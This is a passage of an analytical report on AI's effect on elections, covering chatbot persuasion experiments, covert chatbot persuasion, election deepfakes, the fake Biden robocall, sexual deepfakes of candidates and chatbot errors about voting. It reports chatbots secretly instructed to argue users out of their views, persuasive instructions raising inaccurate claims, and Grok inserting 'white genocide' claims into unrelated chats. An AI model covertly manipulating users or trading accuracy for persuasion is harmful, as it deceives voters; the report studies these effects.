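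This seems to contradict Kalla and Broockman, since the candidates had party labels and an election was near. But Kalla and Broockman studied real campaigns, whose leaflets voters could throw away. Lin and Czarnek's participants had agreed to a conversation and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. For that reason, Nature Asia (2025) says it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political environments.

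Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 percent more in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52 percent more. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

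How a model was refined after its main training and what it was told to do appeared to affect its persuasiveness more than its size or the tailoring of arguments to each voter, the two things many people worry about most. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect, and tailoring added less than half a point. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined the later one differently. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

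This kind of persuasion reduces accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the AI's claims with software they had tested against professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 percent of all the claims as accurate. But when the later version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions, nearly 30 percent of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

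The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign that only wanted a convincing chatbot could therefore misinform voters unintentionally.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, either an AI or a human tried to change a British participant's mind on one of ten policies. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The table shows how far each group moved people on the 0-to-100 scale, compared with a neutral chat on another topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

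| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from quantity. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

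People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the team also tested whether conversations could get them to donate money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. This is good evidence that a chatbot can change what people do, although giving away part of a bonus is a much smaller step than voting against one's party.

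Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision to donate. The damage from the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes mostly faded within a week. Conversations therefore have a longer-lasting effect than clips, but most of that effect also fades well before a distant election.

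### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. Outside experiments, chatbot users usually choose the subject, so a company or government that wanted to influence them would have to bring up politics. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok did this clumsily, inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

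Researchers built a working chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

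The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Both choices should have made covert persuasion easier.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |
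| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, as much as the average 2016 advert moved ratings of a candidate. The effect on the combined scale was just large enough to distinguish from zero, but the one-point change in support for the payment was too small to do so. Velez and colleagues surveyed people weekly during the eight weeks and found no clear sign that the effect grew.

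Kalla also co-wrote the 2017 review of campaign contact, so the two sceptical results share an author. But Velez and colleagues registered their plan before the experiment, and reproduced the large effect of an open conversation as well as finding a small effect for a covert one.

### Why the results differ

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the covert argument, and part of the gap comes from people the covert argument never reached. After five weeks only a third of the group had met it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's chatbot. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, which left four in ten who never had. Being in that group raised a person's chance of meeting the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure estimates the effect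 on the people it reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

The calculation, which assumes that the secret instructions affected only people who encountered the argument, accounts for about half of the tenfold gap. Even those who encountered the argument moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation.

The length of the argument probably explains some of the remaining gap. A covert mention typically took up 54 words in a conversation about something else, about a quarter of what the chatbot wrote about basic income in the open conversation. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that much of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from the number of claims it makes. However, the third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument heard it 2.4 times as often as the third with the fewest, and their views shifted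 no more.

The researchers also questioned people about the open conversation immediately after it, while a covert mention might have come weeks before the final survey. If the effect of an open conversation faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in Britain, it would fall from 0.36 standard deviations to between 0.13 and 0.15 after a month. That would still be about twice the estimated effect of the covert argument on the people it reached, but the tenfold gap would be much smaller. Velez and colleagues estimated a larger covert effect, about 0.14, among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey. This suggests that the effect fades, although those people were not a random group.

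The covert chatbot was less persuasive than the one that argued openly. People in the open conversation knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it changed their views anyway. The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening and could then make its case only in passing. Even so, its users were a little more likely than others to find it biased, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose covert chatbot argued more forcefully would have a larger effect, but users would also be more likely to notice.

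Whether people choose to discuss politics with a chatbot matters as much as secrecy. The participants whose views changed most were paid to discuss a topic that researchers had picked. Otherwise, people rarely talk politics with a chatbot. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent included a request for advice on how to vote. People who do raise the subject are likely to be the most politically engaged, who are usually the hardest to persuade. But someone who asks a chatbot how to vote wants an answer, and none of these experiments tested people who had sought advice on their own.

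Velez and colleagues think that covert persuasion would have even less effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But they also give reasons why a determined company might achieve a larger effect. They gave the model deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to be persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training alone could add several points. The one-point result is therefore good evidence about covert, restrained instructions to an ordinary chatbot, but weaker evidence about a model built to persuade.

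None of the chatbot experiments measured how people voted. Participants answered surveys or, in one case, gave away pennies, and no opposing campaign could reply. Lasting effects make it unlikely that participants were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear, as Hackenburg and colleagues argued from their follow-up after five to ten months. But early campaign contact also changed people's survey answers, and Kalla and Broockman found that the effect had disappeared by election day.

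These findings don't apply well to incident reports, which mostly concern clips, recordings and images. The British participants typically spent 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot, far longer than someone who scrolled past the fake Connolly broadcast spent on it, so the 21-point effect is not evidence of what such a clip can do. The relevant experiments, on clips and adverts, found small effects or effects that soon faded.

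The largest measured effects came from text conversations, which rarely reach incident databases when they are private. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold such conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper.

The fake Connolly withdrawal and the Biden robocall differ from everything in these experiments because a fake can keep people at home without changing their opinion of a candidate. Its effect depends more on the share of people who believe it than on any change in their attitudes, and they need to believe it only until the polls close.

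## From a persuasion effect to an election result

A persuasion effect describes only the people who saw a message. To work out what it did to an election, one also needs the share of voters who saw the message and the size of the winning margin. Let e be the share of voters who see a message, and p the share of those viewers who change their vote because of it. If they switch from one candidate to the main rival, the first candidate loses ep and the rival gains ep, so the gap between them moves by twice that:

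change in margin from switching = 2 × e × p

Viewers who stay at home take a vote from the first candidate without giving one to the rival, so the gap moves half as far:

change in margin from abstention = e × p

Suppose a candidate leads by 5 points and 20 percent of voters see a damaging fake. The lead would disappear if 12.5 percent of those viewers switched from the candidate to the rival (2 × 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.05), or if 25 percent stayed home instead of voting for the candidate (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05).

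Those percentages are of all viewers, many of whom never supported the leader. In a race at 52.5 to 47.5, about 24 percent of the leader's supporters among the viewers would have to switch, or about 48 percent would have to stay at home. The figure p is also net, since a viewer who votes for the target out of anger at the fake cancels out one who abandons the target.

Real campaign messages have had a far smaller effect than this. The average advert in the 2016 experiments moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points. Shown to 20 percent of voters, such an advert would move the margin by less than 0.3 points. Campaign contact in the last two months of American general elections persuades an average of one voter in 800, which would move the margin by 0.05 points at the same reach.

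### The Slovak margin

Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by 5 points in 2023, the same gap as in the example, and about 3 million people voted. Kőváry Sólymos's figures for the vote-rigging recording add up to about 143,000 views. If every view had come from a different voter, e would be just under 5 percent, and more than half of the viewers would have had to switch directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to produce that gap. Even if every viewer had stayed at home instead of voting for Progressive Slovakia, that would not have accounted for the whole gap.

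The view count is a minimum. But even if 600,000 voters heard the recording, which fits the experts' guess of hundreds of thousands, one in eight of them would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Slovakia has many parties, so few listeners were Progressive Slovakia voters to begin with. If the two parties had otherwise tied, each would have had about 20.5 percent of the vote, so around six in ten of the Progressive Slovakia supporters who heard the recording would have had to switch.

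The better argument for an effect was that the recording brought Smer's supporters out to vote. Each extra supporter adds one vote to the margin, so to account for a 5-point gap, the recording would have had to bring out 150,000 people who would otherwise have stayed at home, more than a fifth of everyone who voted for Smer. An effect a tenth of that size is much easier to believe, but it would not have changed which party came first.

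Two more terms make the sum more realistic. An effect fades before polling day, and a fake often reaches people who already oppose its target:

change in margin from switching = 2 × e × s × q × d

Here s is the share of viewers who would otherwise have voted for the target, q is the share of those viewers who switch, and d is the share of the effect that lasts until the vote. In the example with a 5-point lead, s is 0.525. If the fake appears a month early and 40 percent of its effect lasts, as with GPT-4o's conversations in Britain, q has to rise from 24 to about 60 percent to erase the lead. If the fake circulates mainly among the rival's supporters and only a tenth of its viewers back the target, the margin would move by only 4 points even if all of them switched.

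The Slovak recording appeared two days before the vote, so any effect it had was unlikely to fade much by then. But it may have mostly reached people who already agreed with it, since two politicians sympathetic to its message were among the first to spread it, and their followers presumably shared their views.

Some campaigns may not be trying to reach the other side at all. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests, while calling this speculation, that the AI videos in Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles were mostly meant to spread among online influencers who already liked him. Such videos can bring in donations and followers from all over the country, though few of these people can vote in Los Angeles. The formula leaves out this route, because a video that persuades nobody can still raise money for canvassers and adverts that persuade a few people.

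### Where small effects are enough

The same arithmetic is much less reassuring when the gap is small. In Romania's annulled first round, the prime minister missed the runoff by fewer than 3,000 votes. A fake that reached 300,000 voters could have changed who went through by moving just one in 200 of them from the second-placed candidate to the third. That is about the average effect of an advert in 2016.

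Thresholds for entering parliament create close races that the headline result does not show. In Slovakia, Republika won 4.75 percent and needed 5, a shortfall of about 7,500 votes. If 600,000 people had heard the recording, it would have had to lead only one in 80 of them to vote for Republika instead of staying at home. This did not happen, but it would have given a far-right party seats without changing the order of the top two parties.

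Nobody could prove afterwards that a fake had changed the result of a close election. Almost anything, including the weather, could have decided a race won by a few hundred votes, and an effect of half a percent is far too small for a poll to detect. So a fake is most likely to have changed the result in the races where that is hardest to check.

Messages sent in the last days before an election are a worry because their effect has no time to fade and the target has little time to reply. They are most dangerous when they reach only one side's supporters. Suppose a candidate leads by 5,100 to 4,900 in a town of 10,000 voters, and someone sends 2,000 of them a false notice that the vote is postponed. A tenth of the recipients believe it and stay at home. If the recipients are chosen at random, the leader loses 102 votes on average and the rival loses 98, so the lead shrinks from 200 votes to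 196. If they are all the leader's supporters, the leader loses 200 votes and the race is tied.

The Biden robocall was a more serious attempt than the Connolly video because it went largely to likely Biden supporters. The New Orleans magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost one dollar, according to Tuquero's review of the 2024 campaign. In a town of that size, the list of phone numbers would probably have been harder to get than the voice.

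### Voters who ask a chatbot

Long conversations with chatbots have the largest measured effects, so it matters how many voters have them. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October found that 8 percent of American adults were using chatbots to find information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Most of these users wanted to know candidates' positions (76 percent) or check something they had heard (71 percent), according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news summary of the survey. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That is about 3 percent of all adults, but the estimate is rough because the 40 percent figure comes from 427 people and has a margin of error of nearly six points.

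A May poll had produced a higher number. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, found that 15 percent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and called them a "small but potentially decisive share". The two figures need not conflict, because people do not do everything they plan to, and "political information" is broader than information about the coming election. But whether that share could be decisive depends on p as well as e, and the poll measured only how many people planned to ask.

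The table combines these audiences with the effects that Velez and colleagues measured for basic income. This assumes, generously, that a conversation would change people's choice of candidate as easily as it changed their support for a monthly payment, and that every chatbot pushed voters in the same direction.

| Scenario | Share of voters (e) | Share who switch (p) | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
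| Everyone who uses a chatbot for election information has one openly persuasive conversation | 8% | 21% | 3.4 points |
| Only those who ask how to choose have one | 3.2% | 21% | 1.3 points |
| Every chatbot user meets eight weeks of covert argument | 50% | 1% | 1 point |

The top two rows would shrink to about 1.3 and 0.5 points if 40 percent of the effect survived until the vote. The bottom row deserves attention despite its tiny p, because about half of American adults use chatbots. An effect too small for a person to notice could therefore move the margin almost as much as long arguments with the few who ask for advice. That row is also the least certain, because the one-point change was too small to distinguish from zero. No single company has all of the users, and the effects of chatbots that pushed in opposite directions would largely cancel out.

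The questions people currently ask chatbots offer little opportunity for either kind of persuasion. Bode and Groome write that Jonathan Nagler of New York University presented two collections of chatbot conversations at a meeting of researchers just before the midterms. Between 5 and 18 percent of the queries were political, and far more of those asked for facts, such as the date of the election, than for a judgement about whom to support.

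Wrong factual answers can also keep people from voting. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote, and who may do so, were mostly accurate, about 92 to 95 percent of the time. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of the election users asked about registration, polling places or postal voting, which again comes to about 3 percent of adults. If 8 percent of them got a wrong answer and none of those people then voted, that would be about one adult in 400. The margin would change by less, because both parties would lose some of these voters. But accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish, and errors that mainly affect one group of voters cancel out less between the parties.

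### What Talarico's victory can show

The headline of Javaid's NPR report, that AI adverts "didn't sway voters" in the midterms, is a causal claim. Testing it requires comparing voters who saw the adverts with similar voters who did not, and an election result does not provide that comparison.

James Talarico's result in Texas is the obvious example. He beat Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, by 55.1 percent to 43.0. That is a lead of 12.1 points, or about 1.2 million votes. The lead is the result of a subtraction:

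observed lead = lead without the adverts − effect of the adverts

We know Talarico's actual lead, but not what it would have been without the AI adverts. If 60 percent of Texas voters saw an AI advert against him and one viewer in a hundred switched to Paxton because of it, the adverts cost him 1.2 points, and his lead would have been 13.3 points without them. Someone who looked only at the result could not tell this from a race in which the adverts did nothing. Talarico's victory rules out an effect larger than the lead he would have had without the adverts. To erase his lead in this example, another one in ten viewers would have had to switch.

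An effect of 1.2 points would have mattered in other years. In 2018 it would have been nearly half of the 2.6-point margin by which Ted Cruz kept Texas's other Senate seat.

The other races on the Texas ballot give a rough idea of how Talarico might have done without the fakes. The Democratic candidates for attorney general and lieutenant governor won by 6.5 and 6.1 points. They probably faced far fewer AI adverts, since the Senate contest was the most expensive in history, but Talarico did about six points better than either. This is some evidence against a huge effect. But Talarico also had a different opponent. *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) credited the win partly to moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton's scandals, and partly to Talarico's success in presenting faith as a Democratic strength. If those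 advantages added eight points to his margin, the adverts could have reduced it by two without the comparison showing it.

Radcliffe's explanations are plausible, but they date from election night, when the early count gave Talarico 60 percent and nobody had tested them. Like the claims about AI, they list causes of a victory without measuring any of them.

The adverts may even have helped their target. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought that Paxton took a needless risk with an AI advert and would have done better to rely on Talarico's quotes alone. In the same article, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor pointed out that an advert's emotional impact can last even when voters recognise it as synthetic. A 12-point win is compatible with both Kreps' worry about a backlash and O'Connor's about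 lasting damage.

Comparing the parties doesn't show whether AI adverts work either. Republican-affiliated groups made 90 percent of them, according to Deck, and the Republicans lost Texas, but campaigns don't choose their tactics at random. A campaign that is behind has more reason to try something risky, and parties move money to the races that look close. The Wesleyan Media Project recorded that in late October advertising was rising sharply in Senate races in states such as Kansas and Iowa and slowing in North Carolina and Georgia. If campaigns advertise most where they are in trouble, the places with the most adverts will often have the worst results, even if every advert gains votes.

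### Claims of no effect need data too

Brennen and colleagues made this point more generally in March 2025 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. They thought that the worst predictions about 2024 had clearly failed, but that there was just as little data to support the conclusion that AI had no effect.

Their evidence was how hard it had been to find their 71 cases. Google and Meta label political adverts that use AI, but the data researchers can download left out the labels, so research assistants had to look for a small grey line on the screen that read "digitally created". Political consultants sent in very few examples, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. A team at Purdue University, which also counted posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017, had found just under 500 examples, and Brennen and colleagues thought even that was far below the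 real number.

The objection is fair, but it is mostly about e. A complete archive of AI adverts would show how much material there was and, with viewing figures, how many people saw it, but not how it affected them. The experiments already give a good idea of p for adverts and clips. Anyone who thinks AI decided a 5-point race has to assume both a very large hidden audience and an effect many times greater than researchers have measured, whereas the opposite view requires only that the hidden material was much like the material in the experiments. Sceptics overreach, however, when they argue that AI had no effect because it did not decide the election.

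Some experts who were sceptical about AI's effect on the 2024 election were careful on this point. Daniel Schiff of Purdue told Tuquero that there had been no massive last-minute campaign to mislead people about polling places, and that AI misinformation was "unlikely to have been the determinative factor in at least the presidential election". That allows for small effects and for effects on local races. Other conclusions in the same article go further than the evidence. Schiff thought detection, public warnings and bans had all mattered, and the article says the precautions appeared to have paid off. They may have, but there was no 2024 election without the precautions to compare against.

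The article also makes this mistake about a falsehood that didn't depend on AI. Donald Trump repeatedly said that Democrats were bringing in illegal immigrants to vote, and Tuquero writes that polling showed the claim "paid off", because more than half of Americans said in October that they were concerned about noncitizens voting. But the poll doesn't show how many would have been concerned if Trump had never made the claim.

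### How to measure an effect on votes

Randomly choosing who gets an advert is the best way to find out what it does. Researchers can pick areas at random, have the campaign advertise in half of them, and compare the official vote counts. Coppock, Green and Porter did this with digital adverts in Florida during the 2018 midterms. Because the ballot is secret, they could compare how people voted only by area. American states do keep records of who voted, so researchers can measure an effect on turnout person by person.

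The difficulty is size. Two randomly chosen groups always differ a little by chance, and the chance difference shrinks only with the square root of the number of people. In a close two-way race, a study that is to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, by the usual statistical standard, needs roughly this many people in each group:

people per group ≈ 4 / p²

| Share of viewers who switch (p) | People needed in each group | Change in margin if 20% of voters see the message |
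|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 250 | 5 points |
| 1% | about 40,000 | 0.4 points |
| 0.7% | about 80,000 | 0.3 points |
| 0.125% (one in 800) | about 2.5 million | 0.05 points |

Good information about how people voted before can cut these sample sizes considerably, but small effects still need much larger samples than big ones. A fake strong enough to overturn a 5-point race would show up in a survey experiment with 500 people, and experiments with thousands have not found an effect that large from clips or adverts. Detecting the small effects that could tip a very close race takes samples larger than many electorates. So researchers can refute the most dramatic claims with small experiments, but they may never be able to settle the modest ones.

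An experiment that shows an AI advert to one group and nothing to another measures the effect of the whole advert, most of which may have little to do with AI. To find out what AI added, researchers should show the second group the same message made without it. For the video in which a fake Talarico recited real posts, the second group could watch an actor read the posts or see the text on a plain screen. This would also test Kreps's advice to let the quotes speak for themselves.

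The most informative experiment would send a deceptive fake to randomly chosen voters just before an election, but this would be unethical because it would inflict the harm being studied. Platforms could do something close to it by showing a warning on a suspicious clip to a random half of the people who see it, then comparing what the two groups believe a day later. The difference would measure the warning's effect and give a minimum for how many people the clip fooled without it.

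Platforms also record which accounts a clip appeared to, when, and for how long. With these exposure logs, incident reports could give the number of people reached instead of a view count. The logs alone would be weak evidence about p, because recommendation systems show a clip to the people most likely to be interested in it, who already differ from everyone else. But the timing of a removal can help. The fake Connolly broadcast was online for almost 12 hours. People who opened Facebook shortly before Meta removed the broadcast were probably much like those who opened Facebook shortly after, and only the earlier group could have seen it there. A survey that week asking both groups whether they thought the election was still on and whether they then voted would have come close to an experiment.

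If no platform will cooperate, researchers can compare voting in different places. American television adverts go out by media market, so voters on one side of a county line may see an AI advert that their neighbours do not. Suppose the attacked candidate's party falls from 52 to 49 percent of the vote in counties that got the advert and from 50 to 48 percent in those that did not. The drops are three points and two points, so the estimated effect is one point. This method works only if the vote would have changed by the same amount in both sets of counties without the advert, which is doubtful if the campaign bought the advert where its opponent was already losing support. It also works badly for anything that spreads online, because voters in the comparison counties will have seen it too.

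Brennen and colleagues suggested that platforms add a field to their advert data recording whether an advert used AI, and that states require such data or set up public archives of digital political adverts. Adding the field would be a small change that makes several of these studies easier, because researchers could match AI adverts with the areas where they ran. These measures would not cover private messages or the posts of people who never buy an advert.

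## Harms that do not depend on changing votes

Some harms from AI in elections can be proved without knowing how anybody voted. A forged call can expose the person whose phone number it displays to harassment, and a sexual deepfake injures the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. Evidence of these harms is easier to collect than evidence about votes, but reports often leave it out and instead contain speculation about the election result.

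### The New Hampshire robocall

The fake Joe Biden call of January 2024 is probably the best-documented case of AI election deception. Investigators for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, obtained the emails and payment records, interviewed the man responsible, and reconstructed the operation almost hour by hour in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician on the morning of Saturday 20 January, three days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary. The magician used the website of the voice software company ElevenLabs to imitate Biden's voice, and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. In the recording, the fake voice said "malarkey", a word Biden often uses, and told Democrats to "save your vote for the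 November election". Biden's name was not on the ballot, and Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state party, was helping to run a campaign to get voters to write it in. Kramer arranged for the calls to display her phone number.

Reports differ even on the number of calls. Calvet-Bademunt (2025) wrote in *The AI Election Panic* that up to 20,000 voters received them, while CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the FCC had based its fine on Kramer's "3,000 spoofed calls".

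| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 | Calls Kramer first asked for | His message to the calling company |
| Up to 20,000 | Voters said to have received a call | Calvet-Bademunt |
| 9,581 | Calls the company started | The company's answer to a subpoena |
| 5,000 | People Kramer said he had called | His interview with investigators |
| 3,000 | Calls the FCC checked in order to set the fine | The FCC's sample of the 9,581 |

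The best figure is 9,581, because it comes from the company that placed the calls. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) mentioned "thousands" of residents, which is vague but correct. The 9,581 figure is not a count of listeners, since Kramer told the company to leave the message on answering machines too, and some people will have hung up or deleted it. Reports also changed other details. The law firm Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) called Kramer a Republican operative, although he had been working for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's Democratic rivals. Phillips's campaign denied any involvement in the calls.

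The evidence fully supports two of the five claims, since the calls went out and both Kramer and the magician admitted that AI had made the voice. There is some evidence for the third, that the calls misled people. Sullivan's phone had rung 11 times by about 8 p.m. on the Sunday, and one woman said that she had received a call from President Biden and asked to come off the list. She apparently believed at least that the number on her screen was genuine. But someone could believe that Biden had called and still vote. On the fourth claim, the number of calls is known, but not the number of people who heard the message.

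The fifth claim, that it changed something that matters, is proven for Sullivan, who left her dinner and spent that evening and all of the next day correcting the message. An effect on turnout is not proven. About 124,000 people voted, and Biden won as a write-in candidate by roughly 55,000 votes, nearly six times the number of calls, so the calls could not have changed the winner. They could still have kept a few hundred people at home without anyone noticing.

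State records of who voted might still show whether the call reduced turnout. If Kramer's list held about 25,000 names, some 15,000 people on it never got the call, because the company stopped calling at 7:12 p.m. As long as the company dialled in no meaningful order, those people would make a good comparison group. With groups of that size, researchers could detect a fall in turnout of about two percentage points, or nearly 200 voters.

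### A fine and an acquittal

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It set the fine at $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had checked, then doubled the total because it considered the offence especially serious. It had to show only that Kramer had displayed a false number and meant to defraud or cause harm. It did not have to show that anyone had acted on the message, and it did not estimate how many people had stayed at home. The 2010 law covers false caller ID whatever the call contains, so Kramer would have broken it even if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

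In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI. Prosecutors had alleged the message suggested that voting in the primary would rule out voting in November, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). The script implies this but does not state it outright.

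The fine and the acquittal are compatible. The FCC decided its case on documents, under a law about phone numbers, after Kramer had failed to answer the proposed fine. The jury considered different offences and had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. The fine therefore doesn't prove that the calls suppressed any votes, and they may have done harm despite the acquittal.

### Sexual deepfakes of candidates

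In April 2022, about three weeks before the Northern Ireland Assembly election, Cara Hunter learned that a pornographic video that seemed to show her was spreading on WhatsApp. Hunter was defending a seat for the Social Democratic and Labour Party. Strangers sent her explicit messages, and she has said that a man propositioned her in the street. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 903.

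Hunter kept her seat by 14 votes, so the video came close to changing the result even if it moved very few people. But we can conclude that it harmed her without knowing how many votes it lost her. A viewer who knows that such a video is fake can still pass it on to humiliate its target. A single message from a stranger is enough to establish that the humiliation happened, though a count of viewers would show how far it spread.

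Whether AI was involved also matters less than usual here. In Hunter's case, the attribution to AI appears to rest largely on her own denial, as it did with Muharrem İnce's tape in Turkey. Even if she is right that she is not in the video, somebody could have made it without AI by relabelling a clip of a woman who looks like her. The video would then be a cheapfake, but the messages she received would have been just as bad.

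Existing counts of such material are too low. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, reported that it had searched 11 deepfake websites for the names of members of Congress. It found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual images of 26 members, 25 of them women, or about one in six of the women in Congress. Several mentions can refer to the same image, so the number of people affected is the more useful figure. Earlier that year Channel 4 News had found altered sexual pictures of more than 30 British politicians on one website. Both searches covered sites that anyone can visit, so neither would have found Hunter's video, which spread through private messages.

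Many targets never report what happened. Some do not know about the video, because it is on a site they would never visit and nobody tells them. Others know but stay silent, because a public complaint would alert many more people to the video, and some of them would look for it. The risk is greatest just before a vote, when a candidate has no time to recover from the publicity. A complaint may also achieve little. Hunter has said that the police told her they lacked the means to find out who had made the video.

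This silence affects which fakes the databases record. A rule that favours fakes with a documented consequence, such as an official complaint, works reasonably well for a false announcement that a candidate has withdrawn, because the candidate has every reason to complain. It works badly for sexual deepfakes, because their targets often have good reason to keep quiet. No database records the women who decided not to stand after seeing what happened to Hunter.

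### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline could keep somebody from voting, even if nobody has forged anything. Such mistakes are easy to make because the rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains. Several groups tested chatbots before the 2026 midterms and reported failure rates from about 5 to 90 percent.

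Kevin Greene's audit at Princeton found the lowest rates. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on a study of seven chatbots by the consultancy Dewey Square Group. In Time's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) covered another study. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots between February and August. Its vice-president, Lawrence Norden, explained the results to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The highest rate came from a company called Forum AI and appeared in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

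| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Inaccurate | 5 to 8% |
| Dewey Square | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Dewey Square | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Study reported by Nix | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Brennan Center | Contained a factual error | One in three |
| Brennan Center | Contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation | Half |
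| Forum AI | Contained a factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The figures differ mostly because the groups asked different questions and counted different things. Forum AI's 90 percent includes answers that were factually correct but, in its judgement, biased or badly sourced. The Brennan Center asked about conspiracy theories, and Norden told Hendrix that his team had not studied practical information about how to vote. Dewey Square's 5.9 percent comes closest to what a voter needs to know, because it covers errors that could make someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

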